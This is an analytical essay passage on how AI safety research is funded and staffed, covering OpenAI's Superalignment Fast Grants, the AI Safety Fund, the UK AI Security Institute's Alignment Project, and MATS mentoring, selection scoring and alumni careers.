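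Applications closed on 18 February 2024. OpenAI received 2,700 and funded 50, or just under 2%, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems*. If the whole $10 million went to those 50, the average award was $200,000. That is near the bottom of the advertised range, so only a few recipients can have received close to $2 million.

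It isn't clear how much of the money came from OpenAI. A commenter on a forum post, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, claimed that at least half came from Schmidt's philanthropy, but gave no evidence. The grants also included more than $2 million that OpenAI had already planned to give as prizes, according to a note on the transcript of Burns's talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

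OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of recipients. The easiest to find are those whose universities announced the award, which probably leaves out some nonprofits and individuals.

Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at Virginia, received $200,000 to study how models can learn from human supervision that is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent. He also planned to compare training data from people with data from AI. Zhiyuan Li, a machine-learning theorist at TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, shared a grant with Sanjeev Arora of Princeton. According to TTIC's *Research Highlight*, their subject was weak-to-strong generalisation, the first of OpenAI's preferred directions.

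Oxford's grant supports a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal. He uses interpretability methods to study how language models reason. Oxford engineers Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt supervise him. Chien-Ju Ho of Washington University in St. Louis received $133,000 from OpenAI to study weak supervision, as WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports. This was probably a Fast Grant too, judging by its subject and size.

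The professors who received grants already had jobs, so the grants gave them money and perhaps a new subject, but not a new post. Venhoff's case may be different, because doctoral students often can't start without funding. Some of the work may also have advanced capabilities. Meng hoped to find a method that lets a model learn more from messy data, which would probably make the model more capable as well as easier to align.

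These university announcements were written when the projects began, so they describe plans rather than results. Without a list from OpenAI, an outsider can't count the papers the programme produced or find out how many of the 50 recipients still work on alignment.

### After the team closed

Li and Arora received their grant in April 2024. A month later, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team had lasted less than a year. When OpenAI announced it in mid-2023, the company pledged 20% of its computing power to the work over four years, according to The Next Web.

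OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn any grants. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) appeared in November, six months after the team had gone, and Oxford evidently still expected the money. But recipients had probably lost some of their contacts, and a programme that owes its existence to a few enthusiasts is easy to drop. OpenAI credited 18 people as contributors to the announcement, including Sutskever, Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, who wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen".

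The graduate fellows had more to lose. OpenAI had told them that the fellowship was for one year "in the first instance" and that it hoped to continue. It seems neither to have continued the fellowship nor to have held a second round of grants. The end of the team is the obvious explanation, though OpenAI had never promised a second round, and Schmidt may have agreed to pay for only one. A student who took up alignment in 2024 with several years of a doctorate left would have needed another funder by 2025.

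Schmidt was one possible funder. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that he and his wife Wendy founded in 2024, has since awarded more than $10 million to 27 safety projects. It arranged for OpenAI to supply API access, but the programme no longer depended on any team inside the company.

In February 2026, OpenAI also granted $7.5 million to a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation plans to pay for independent testing of models and for foundational safety research, though its plans are still fairly general.

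### Funds with several donors

A fund with many donors should be safer than a programme run by one team, since no single company can end it by reorganising. It should also give each lab less control over who gets the money.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The four companies were the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the money.

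The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that share over $5 million. The average grant is at least $450,000, more than twice the average Fast Grant. Only four of the 11 grantees are universities. The others include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and SecureBio, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. A grant of this size can cover a few salaries for a year or two at an organisation with its own staff, but it pays for only one project, on a subject the fund had asked for.

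In June 2025, the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing down. The Forum, which the labs had founded, took over the fund that they had first entrusted to Meridian, an outside organization. The Forum said it would spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. Probably less than half of the original sum was left, because an earlier group of grantees had already received a share.

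The Alignment Project is larger, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, runs it. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several public funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, when the institute announced the first grants. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) is about a fifth of that.

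The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and gave each team four weeks to improve its proposal with help from an assigned researcher. A separate panel made the final assessment, and 60 projects received funding. If the whole £27 million went to them, the average grant was £450,000, or about $600,000.

Labs could have had some say in which projects were funded. The institute's *How to apply* allows each funder to score full applications by its own criteria. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection and only paid for more of the projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, because the institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before it announced OpenAI's grant. Anthropic was in the coalition from the beginning and so had more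 opportunity to influence the result, but no public record shows how any funder scored the proposals.

OpenAI also explained why it pays outsiders. It argued that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing, but have no such advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work. Outside teams can also test ideas that matter only if today's methods stop working, which a company busy with its next model has little reason to pursue. This is a good argument for grants, though it also suits OpenAI's interests, since a theorist at a university doesn't need inside access to the company.

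| | Superalignment Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Four companies and several philanthropists | Governments, companies and philanthropists |
| Who runs it | OpenAI | The Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute |
| Awards | 50 from 2,700 applications | 11 from over 100 in the later group | 60 from over 800 |
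| Average award | About $200,000 | At least $450,000 | About $600,000 |
| Since then | No known second round | Remaining money for narrow projects | Second round unlikely in 2026 |

Despite the large number of donors, a second round in 2026 became unlikely. In its February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government said that a second round was due to open that summer. The institute still expected this in March, according to its page *Our priority research areas*. By mid-August, the institute said on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

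The institute gave no reason. It may have lacked the money or staff to support another 60 projects, or it may have wanted to see some results first. Its other grants have been smaller. The Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants*. A researcher who missed the first round and spent the spring preparing for the second would have had to look elsewhere. Pooling the money seems to have reduced the labs' control over selection, but applicants cannot yet count on a funding round every year.

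### How far the money goes

OpenAI's graduate fellowship, at $150,000 a year including computing, gives a rough price for one junior researcher. At that price, the average Fast Grant would fund one for 16 months and the average Alignment Project grant would fund one for four years, which is enough time for many students to finish a doctorate. An experienced researcher costs more, so the money would run out sooner.

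Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four projects in the Canadian part of the Alignment Project will each receive up to $165,000 a year. If all four drew the maximum and nobody else contributed, CIFAR's $1 million would last about 18 months.

Grants are still cheap compared with fellowships. The graduate fellowship grant cost $12,500 a month, while an Anthropic fellow in 2026 costs about $32,000 a month in stipend and computing. The Anthropic fellow also gets a mentor and a much larger computing budget, and some of the difference is higher pay. But a donor who wants as many months of safety research as possible, and can find people who need little supervision, should probably give grants.

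There also seem to be plenty of people to fund. The institute shortlisted about one in eight applications to the Alignment Project. If the same share of the proposals OpenAI received had been good enough, it would have had more than 300 to choose from, and it funded 50. This is only a guess, because the two funders asked for different things and OpenAI had encouraged people with no alignment experience to apply. Even if the true number was half that, money was scarcer than good proposals.

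The grants have attracted established academics who might not otherwise have worked on safety. The Alignment Project supports the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* names three more professors, including Ben Van Roy, who is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system. Each professor who takes up alignment adds one person to the independent field without taking a job from a newcomer, though they may displace another applicant for the same grant.

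But she already had a permanent post, and she can return to her old subject whenever she likes. A grant mostly adds jobs for students and junior researchers, and those jobs end when the money runs out. A university is unlikely to create a professorship in alignment because of a 16-month grant. A nonprofit can hire someone, but it has to let them go if its next application fails.

New organisations also have trouble with the payment terms. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. The delay matters little to a large university, but the founders of a new three-person nonprofit may have no other way to pay themselves for the first month.

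A funder that wants a group to last can pay for the group itself. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, which Atticus Geiger leads. According to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, the money was for course materials and a mentoring programme as well as research. The average Alignment Project grant is nearly as large, so the grants differ mainly in purpose. Geiger's group can use its grant to train newcomers, although it too has to find more funding after two years.

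Grants also don't stop labs from hiring the people they fund. A student who completes a doctorate on weak-to-strong generalisation with OpenAI's money has spent years on a problem OpenAI chose and has published results that any recruiter can read. By then the grant has usually run out, and the university has nothing more to offer them.

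## How does mentoring by lab staff work in MATS and similar programmes?

In MATS, lab employees supervise the research and donors pay for it, whereas a lab that gives a grant supplies money and usually very little supervision. Dhan (2026) calls the programme "philanthropically-funded" in *Apply by Jun. 7*, a notice from MATS's operations staff. Some organisations also donate credits for using AI models, as MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, said in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

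Mentoring takes very little of the labs' staff time or money. MATS expects a mentor to meet each fellow for at least an hour a week and to answer messages in between. Even if this really takes three or four hours a week, a lab employee can get to know a researcher over 12 weeks in less than 50 hours of work, while someone else pays the researcher's living costs.

### Twelve weeks and an extension

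MATS divides its research into tracks, which are broad areas such as theory or policy, and each track into streams. The largest is the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on language models. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's cohort as the biggest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

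Applicants first apply to one or more tracks and take tests. Those who advance then apply to specific streams, which may set their own tests and hold interviews. MATS compares this second stage to applying to PhD supervisors.

Fellows work 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. Besides their mentor, most of them meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who tracks the project and helps when it gets stuck. MATS found that the median mentor in winter 2023–24 reported getting 10% more done because of the research managers. Fellows submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

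How much say fellows have in their research depends on the stream. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and leave the day-to-day decisions to the fellows. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that tries to explain neural networks mathematically, hosts its fellows in its offices and agrees on a project with each of them.

In summer 2026, the stream with the closest ties to a lab was called the Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream. It opened with a "Project Pitch Session" run by Anthropic, at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations described projects they wanted to supervise. Fellows had about a week to try out ideas before stating their preferences. The researcher who had pitched a project then became its main mentor and made the important decisions about it. By September the stream had become the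 "Anthropic Stream", and MATS's *Autumn 2026* no longer mentions researchers from other organisations in its description of the pitch session.

After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months to continue their research with a mentor. MATS says it recently accepted about 80% of extension applicants, and that about 75% of all fellows continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, more than 90% of fellows applied. Most fellows therefore spend at least nine months in MATS, and a mentor who stays involved can observe a fellow's work for up to 15 months, compared with the four months that Anthropic's own fellowship normally lasts.

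### What MATS pays

Summer 2026 MATS fellows received a stipend of $15,000 for the 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, and a computing budget of $12,000, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. MATS also paid for housing, meals, travel and office space. Anthropic paid its fellows about three times the weekly MATS stipend, and OpenAI pays its fellows a similar amount.

| Programme | Weekly stipend | Computing budget |
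|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $1,250 | $12,000 in total |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | About $1,150 | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | About $1,600 | Up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks |
| Anthropic and OpenAI safety fellowships, 2026 | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month |

Free housing and food narrow the gap, but even at Berkeley rents they are worth far less than the $2,600 a week needed to close it. Someone with a family and a mortgage elsewhere may benefit little from a room in Berkeley. The low stipend probably matters most to mid-career engineers, for whom Anthropic seems to have raised its own stipend.

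MATS has started to catch up with the labs' fellowships. This summer it announced a winter 2027 stipend of $6,400 a month, roughly a quarter more than the summer rate. Its technical fellows will also have the same compute budget as fellows at the labs, though they may not need it. Kidd said that fellows have to justify what they spend, most spend far less than the limit, and "basically no one has compute limitations".

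### Who chooses

MATS does not pay its mentors. Kidd has said that mentors, rather than fellows, are the programme's "main client", and that they decide who gets in, with help from MATS's staff. He told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS tries to provide "something like a service to mentors". A mentor who doesn't want to read CVs can set applicants a research problem instead, and MATS will hire contractors or build an automated process to do the first round of marking.

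Kidd says this is because good mentors are much scarcer than good fellows. The best mentors will work only with people they think are excellent, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. MATS would therefore also find it hard to impose other rules on them. For example, if it told lab mentors not to recruit their fellows for a year, some would presumably stop volunteering.

MATS has some control over who becomes a mentor. It asks 20 to 40 leading researchers, strategists and heads of organisations to rate mentor applicants. In an earlier round, MATS accepted most applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10 and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. The ratings also helped determine how many fellows each mentor could take. Kidd said this process is the main reason MATS has so many technical mentors, because the advisers have tended to rate governance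 proposals lower.

### The summer 2026 selection

The most detailed account of how MATS picks fellows is an unsigned analysis from May 2026, apparently by MATS (2026). It is on a separate website, and MATS does not seem to have confirmed that it is official. But whoever wrote it had application records, mentors' evaluations and survey answers from several cohorts, and the number of offers it reports, about 120, matches the size of the cohort MATS announced. It is most likely an internal document that someone put online.

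About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against set criteria. (MATS forbids applicants to use language models unless a test allows it.) The roughly 600 top scorers could apply to streams, which ranked the applicants they wanted. About 120 people received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list.

The overall acceptance rate was therefore about 5.5%, and one in five of the applicants who reached the streams were accepted. Kidd thought the rate for Anthropic's fellowship was about 2%.

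MATS screens applicants first, and mentors choose among those who pass. About 1,600 people dropped out or failed before any mentor considered them, and only about 480 after that.

For the empirical track, the analysis gives the formula behind the score:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical skills = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

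Relevance depends on how well the applicant's experience matches the streams they are interested in. It is 1 for a direct match, 0.85 for a neighbouring field and 0.60 for a distant one.

Suppose an applicant scores 80 out of 100 for research and 70 for soft skills. Her scores of 70 for machine-learning engineering, 90 for software engineering and 60 for mathematics give her a technical score of 35 + 27 + 12 = 74. If her research was directly relevant, her total is 40 + 25.9 + 10.5 = 76.4. Equally good research would give her a total of 70.4 if it was in a neighbouring field and 60.4 if it was in a distant one.

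A physicist or biologist thus loses 16 points for working in another field. Even a perfect technical score would raise her total only to 69.5, still well below that of an equally good researcher already in the field. This scoring is a sensible way to find people who will be productive within 12 weeks, but it is less suited to MATS's other aim of finding people whom the usual routes overlook.

The score predicted fairly well which applicants the streams would want. When an applicant ranked by at least one stream was compared with a random applicant ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. This is partly because applicants with low scores never reached the streams, so no stream could rank them. Among those who did reach the streams, the figure was 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

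The streams also looked for different things. Interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Streams on control (ways of keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to) preferred software engineers with good soft skills.

Predicting who would do well once admitted was much harder. In earlier cohorts, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' evaluations. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, helped to predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated participants. This may be because almost everyone admitted was already a good enough programmer that further differences mattered little. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. Anthropic, which also tests programming early, could check whether its own test predicts performance any better.

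Anthropic itself seems to have had a part in selection. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, from the same analysis, refers to a work test that Anthropic designed, apparently for the Megastream. No lab has a formal vote in MATS admissions, but an applicant who did badly on Anthropic's test was presumably less likely to get into that stream. MATS's own score barely correlated with results on the test, though the people who took the test had already passed the earlier stages and so had fairly similar MATS scores.

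### How many mentors work at labs

At least 18 of the roughly 100 MATS mentors in summer 2026 can be identified as frontier lab staff. The *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists 13, all of whom work at Anthropic despite the stream's name. Five more are at Google DeepMind: Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who each had a stream that summer, and Victoria Krakovna, Erik Jenner and David Lindner, whom Kidd named as mentors in January.

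This count is rough and probably too low, since Kidd said there were "many" at Google DeepMind. But the three he named may not all have taken part that summer, and the Megastream's list gives mentors' latest employers. Four of its 13 mentors used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some may have moved after the summer cohort started. Two of the four, Scott Emmons and Milad Nasr, also appear in the selection analysis among mentors whose streams dropped out. Still, it looks as though at least a fifth of the mentors worked at labs and most did not.

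Lab mentors may matter more than you would expect from their numbers, because labs have been hiring quickly. Kidd said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size every year, while FAR.AI, one of the faster-growing nonprofits, was doubling.

### Teacher and recruiter

At least six of Anthropic's 13 Megastream mentors lead a team, a research group or an area of work at the company. For example, Ethan Perez leads a team working on AI control, and Jack Lindsey leads one that studies the "psychology" of models. People in these roles presumably have a say in hiring. The stream looks for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", which is also a fair description of a junior researcher on one of their teams.

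When a lab employee mentors a fellow from one of these programmes, the lab gets to know the fellow's work as well as it knows the work of its own fellows. A nonprofit that wants to hire the fellow has to ask the mentor for a reference. A mentor who also hopes to hire the fellow could give a slightly less favourable reference than the fellow deserves. There is no evidence that MATS mentors have done this, and many of them care a lot about the field. But they have an interest in where their fellows go, and other employers depend on their references.

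A mentor's opinion of a fellow may be less precise than it seems. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on four separate qualities and has found that the ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one general impression and base all four ratings on it. An employer who asks whether a fellow is better at designing experiments or at running them may not get a reliable answer.

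The fellow can gain from the double role. A lab may reject a former physicist because of her CV, but a mentor who has seen her work can correct the mistake. Sara Price went from MATS to a job at Anthropic, where she now leads alignment training. She is also a mentor in the Megastream, and Kidd has cited her as an example of someone who got her job because of MATS.

In the survey from winter 2023–24, the benefits that mentors mentioned most often included helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety and "advancing my particular projects". Recruitment was not among them, perhaps because few mentors were recruiting then or because talking about the field sounded better. But a mentor whose project needs another researcher in June will often still need one in September, so the wish to advance a project can lead to an unplanned job offer.

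### Two mentors' streams

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 60 MATS fellows. He runs his own admissions in parallel with the main process. Applicants spend about ten hours on a small interpretability project of their own and send him the results. For the summer 2026 cohort, around 32 of them then join a five-week online programme, after which he picks about eight for the 12 weeks in person (MATS, 2025).

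The five weeks give Nanda a much better basis for choosing scholars than any application form. They also seem to let him take people he might have rejected based on a form. In a 2025 announcement, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he said that five of his eight scholars at the time had started with very little experience in the field and were doing very well.

In each cohort, about 24 people complete the five weeks of training without getting one of his places. For summer 2026, Conmy planned to interview some of them for his own stream. Both men work at Google DeepMind, so the company's staff can closely assess about 32 promising researchers at a time.

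The later careers are easier to follow for Alex Turner, another long-serving mentor, who has worked at Google DeepMind. With his fellows he developed steering vectors, a way to change a language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. On his website, TurnTrout, he lists where some of them went:

| Fellow | MATS cohort | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Thiergart | 3 | Research lead at MIRI, a safety nonprofit, then the SL5 Task Force, which works on AI security |
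| Alex Cloud | 6 | Co-mentor of the stream, then Anthropic |
| Jacob Goldman-Wetzler | 6 | Accepted an offer from Anthropic |
| Luke Marks | 8 | Redwood Research |

Turner adds that several others went on to the Anthropic Fellows programme. The list is meant to attract applicants, so it names successes and leaves out anyone who went back to an old job. None of the four went to Google DeepMind. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a mentor recruiting for his employer, and it suggests that a good reference from one lab helps people get jobs at other labs and at nonprofits.

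Cloud, who led the subliminal learning project, became a co-mentor one round after he had been a fellow, and continued to mentor. Boyd Kane, who joined the stream for the ninth cohort, names Turner and Cloud as his mentors for the extension. A stream can therefore gain mentors from a second lab simply because that lab hired one of the stream's fellows.

### How mentoring turns into a job

According to Kidd, many AI safety employers have money and unfilled posts but reject most applicants because they aren't good enough or would need too much managing. He thinks MATS helps fellows persuade these employers because fellows leave with a paper in their own name and a reference from a senior researcher, and employers know they got through a demanding selection process.

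Kane similarly advises later fellows that a good paper and a mentor's recommendation will usually help them more in getting a job than applying through a company's website or getting to know people casually. He advises against spending a day a week on job applications during the 12 weeks, since there is time for that in the extension. His rough guess is that 10 to 15% of his cohort got job offers during the main programme or shortly afterwards, which would mean that most fellows look for jobs later. He also thinks the extension means fellows don't have to take the first well-paid capabilities job that comes along.

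In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. There were 123 respondents in all.

| Benefit | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills were the most common single answer, although according to the survey's written summary, connections and CVs dominated and alumni named skills less often. But the CV, connections and reference together made up 75 of the 126 answers, or about 60%, so the summary is right that being known and trusted mattered more to alumni than what they had learned. A strong CV can also reflect real skill. The survey was voluntary, and the people who answered were probably more successful than average.

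References help people get into MATS as well. In the selection analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted admission better than any other kind of reference, but it predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly. People who already know someone in the field therefore have an advantage in admission beyond what the connection shows about their ability, and MATS then gives them more connections.

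### Astra, SPAR and LASR Labs

Other programmes use mentors in a similar way but give lab staff a smaller or less formal role. Astra, which Constellation runs in Berkeley, is the most similar to MATS. Its fellows work full-time with senior researchers, some of them from labs. They share a building with some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows, and may get to know lab staff at lunch even if their mentor works for a nonprofit.

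SPAR is part-time and mostly remote. As in MATS, mentors propose projects and choose who joins them. A lab employee can mentor remotely for an hour or two a week, but a reference based on so little contact is bound to be less detailed. LASR Labs puts small teams together in London to write a paper on a topic their supervisor suggests. Its supervisors have included researchers from Google DeepMind, universities and the UK AI Security Institute. Because each team writes its paper jointly, a supervisor may find it harder to say what any one member could do alone.

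Kidd recommends all three, among others, as ways to gain experience before applying to MATS. Some of Turner's fellows have gone from MATS to Anthropic's fellowship, so people can do several programmes in a row. Someone who spent three months in SPAR, 12 weeks in MATS, a year in the extension and four months as an Anthropic fellow would have trained for nearly two years without getting a permanent job, though she would have several mentors to recommend her.

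## Where do alumni of externally run programmes work?

Alex Turner's list of successful fellows is a poor guide to where MATS alumni usually work. Broader counts suggest that roughly three-quarters of MATS alumni stay in AI safety. It is much harder to find out how many work at frontier labs, because MATS has usually counted lab and nonprofit jobs together.

### How many stay in safety

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which finished in summer 2023. Of about 157 alumni, 72 (46%) responded. Among respondents, 78% were doing safety research, with 49% working or interning on "AI alignment/control" and 29% doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent (1.4%) chose capabilities work.

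The survey's weakness is that about 85 people didn't answer. The true share working in safety could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them did, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the true share was probably a little below 78%.

When MATS opened applications for its ninth cohort, it said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This figure most likely comes from a search of public profiles. In a comment on the 2024 survey, Kidd wrote that MATS was researching where each alumnus had ended up, since the survey was incomplete but the information was usually public. Such a search also finds people who ignore questionnaires, which would make the 80% better evidence than the 78%. But the result still depends on which jobs count as safety, and MATS presumably decided that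 itself.

MATS has since changed the claim twice.

| Announcement | Alumni covered | Share | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth cohort | Graduated before 2025 | 80% | AI safety and security |
| Summer 2026 cohort | No date limit | About 80% | AI safety and security |
| Website, September 2026 | No date limit | 75% | AI alignment, transparency and security |

The date limit matters because many fellows who finished recently are still in the extension phase or looking for work. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* later dropped the limit but kept the same number. Either the newer alumni were doing as well as the older ones, or MATS shortened the sentence without recalculating the number.

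The 75% figure comes from MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which counts 631 participants since 2021 and doesn't explain how MATS calculated the percentage. A count that includes more recent fellows would probably be lower, and the new version names the field slightly differently, so the fall from 80% isn't evidence that alumni are leaving the field.

MATS seems to regard its records as unfinished. Its job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, says the new employee's first tasks include setting up a system for outcomes data, verifying the data MATS has collected automatically and consolidating the historical records. Until that work is done, it would be unwise to make much of a difference of five percentage points.

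There is also one count from outside MATS. Christopher Clay went through 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and thought the share still working in AI safety was similar to MATS's figure. This is useful support because Clay was not reporting on his own programme. But he worked quickly, extracting the data with AI tools and using his own judgement to decide who counted as working in safety. He later said he had used no formal definition of this, and he described the results as directional.

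### Independent researchers, students and the unemployed

In the 2024 survey, about 21 of the 56 respondents working in safety were independent researchers, so more than a third of the people MATS could count as successes had no employer. Some had probably chosen this because a grant let them work on their own ideas. Others would have preferred a job, including one who wrote that they had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

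Just over half of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. That is at most 25 people, but 35 said they were working or interning in alignment. At least ten must therefore have entered this work another way, such as by starting a doctorate, founding a company or taking a post with no formal interviews.

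MATS looked more closely at the extension phase that ran from April to July 2024, which accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. About five months after it ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Six (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were pursuing a doctorate and three (17%) had no paid position. One person had co-founded a new organisation. Only one was working at a technical safety organisation, though elsewhere in the same review MATS puts about 17% at "established orgs", which would be three people.

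MATS reports that 61% of these 18 people worked on safety full-time and another 22% did some safety-related work. The share "working in AI safety" is therefore 61% or 83%, depending on whether the second group counts.

MATS called the three unemployed alumni a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. It blamed a lack of backup plans, gaps in technical skill and the small number of safety positions. The half of the cohort who weren't interviewed may have done better or worse, and with so few people interviewed, one more job offer would have cut the unemployment rate from 17% to 11%. Still, these fellows' mentors had endorsed them for an extension, so they were not the weakest of their year.

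A count of people "in safety" can also hide further training. Of Clay's 647 fellows, 72 (about 11%) had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 20% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, but only 7% for MATS, which suggests that people tend to do MATS late in their training.

This evidence gives some support to the view that MATS enlarged the independent field in its early years, since many of its alumni were working alone or at universities. But much of that growth depended on grants and on people who hoped to find more permanent work. A survey taken at that point would understate how many eventually joined a lab.

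### How many reach frontier labs

MATS reports that most fellows in the 2024 extension wanted to join a frontier lab. Several tried, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person had joined a lab in a technical role outside safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. Many fellows had worried when they finished about the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs asked for.

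If lab mentors were mainly recruiting for their employers, one would expect at least a few of these fellows to have been hired. But this sample is only half of one cohort, five months later. Sara Price, whom MATS quotes in the same review, later joined Anthropic. She probably belonged to that cohort, in which case at least one of the fellows MATS spoke to eventually reached a lab.

People in this field often move between organisations several times. Johannes Treutlein finished MATS in 2022 and began a doctorate at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, before joining Anthropic in 2024, so a count in 2023 would have put him at a university. Thomas Larsen went to MIRI, left to found an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and is now at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. Jay Bailey has left the UK AI Security Institute for Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit. MATS quotes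 13 former participants on its website, three of whom now work at Anthropic. It presumably chose them to promote the programme, so this can't be used to estimate the share of all alumni who work at labs.

The published totals don't provide that estimate either. For the ninth cohort, MATS wrote that its alumni in safety included more than 200 at "Anthropic, GoogleDeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more". Only the first three of these are frontier labs, and the total isn't broken down by employer, so it could include 30 people at labs or 150.

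In the 2024 survey, lab safety staff generally chose "alignment/control", as did staff at nonprofits. Even if everyone in that category worked at a lab, lab staff would make up at most about half of the respondents. The true share must have been far lower, because the category also included people at MIRI, founders of new companies and probably some doctoral students. The share has most likely risen since then, because labs have hired quickly.

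Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows in his dataset, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team. Their work could be in capabilities, but also in policy, communications or product design. The dataset also covers several governance fellowships and one for journalists, Tarbell. MATS supplied 218 of the profiles, fewer than half of the 446 fellows it counted in early 2026, so the sample is incomplete even for MATS.

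### The choice of denominator

Even with a perfect list of employers, people could disagree about how to summarise it. Suppose a programme has 300 alumni, of whom 240 work in safety, including 60 on safety teams at frontier labs. Another 90 of the 240 are independent researchers or doctoral students, so 150, including the 60 at labs, have ordinary safety jobs. 138 alumni answer the programme's survey, and 42 of them are at labs.

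| Lab safety staff as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All alumni | 60 of 300 | 20% |
| Alumni in safety | 60 of 240 | 25% |
| Alumni who answered the survey | 42 of 138 | 30% |
| Alumni with ordinary safety jobs | 60 of 150 | 40% |

A sceptic could correctly quote 40% and a defender 20%. In this example, the survey figure is higher than the true share of all alumni because people at labs were more willing to answer. If they had been busier than other alumni, and so less likely to answer, the survey figure could have been too low.

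Suppose another 15 alumni work at labs outside the safety teams. The labs then employ 75 of the 300, or 25%. Clay's method would count only those 15 and give 5%.

The share of all alumni who work at labs is the most useful measure of whether programmes mainly staff the labs. It doesn't depend on which borderline jobs count as safety work, and it is the closest match to Anthropic's report that over 35% of its own fellows joined the company. The number of alumni in the independent field should also be given as a share of all alumni, so that people who left safety altogether are still counted.

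One source, the selection analysis apparently by MATS, seems to give the lab share directly. It includes career results for 106 people from the alumni survey of the third quarter of 2025. In its "frontier lab" column, the share ranges from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. Across all cohorts, it is about 86 people, or 81%.

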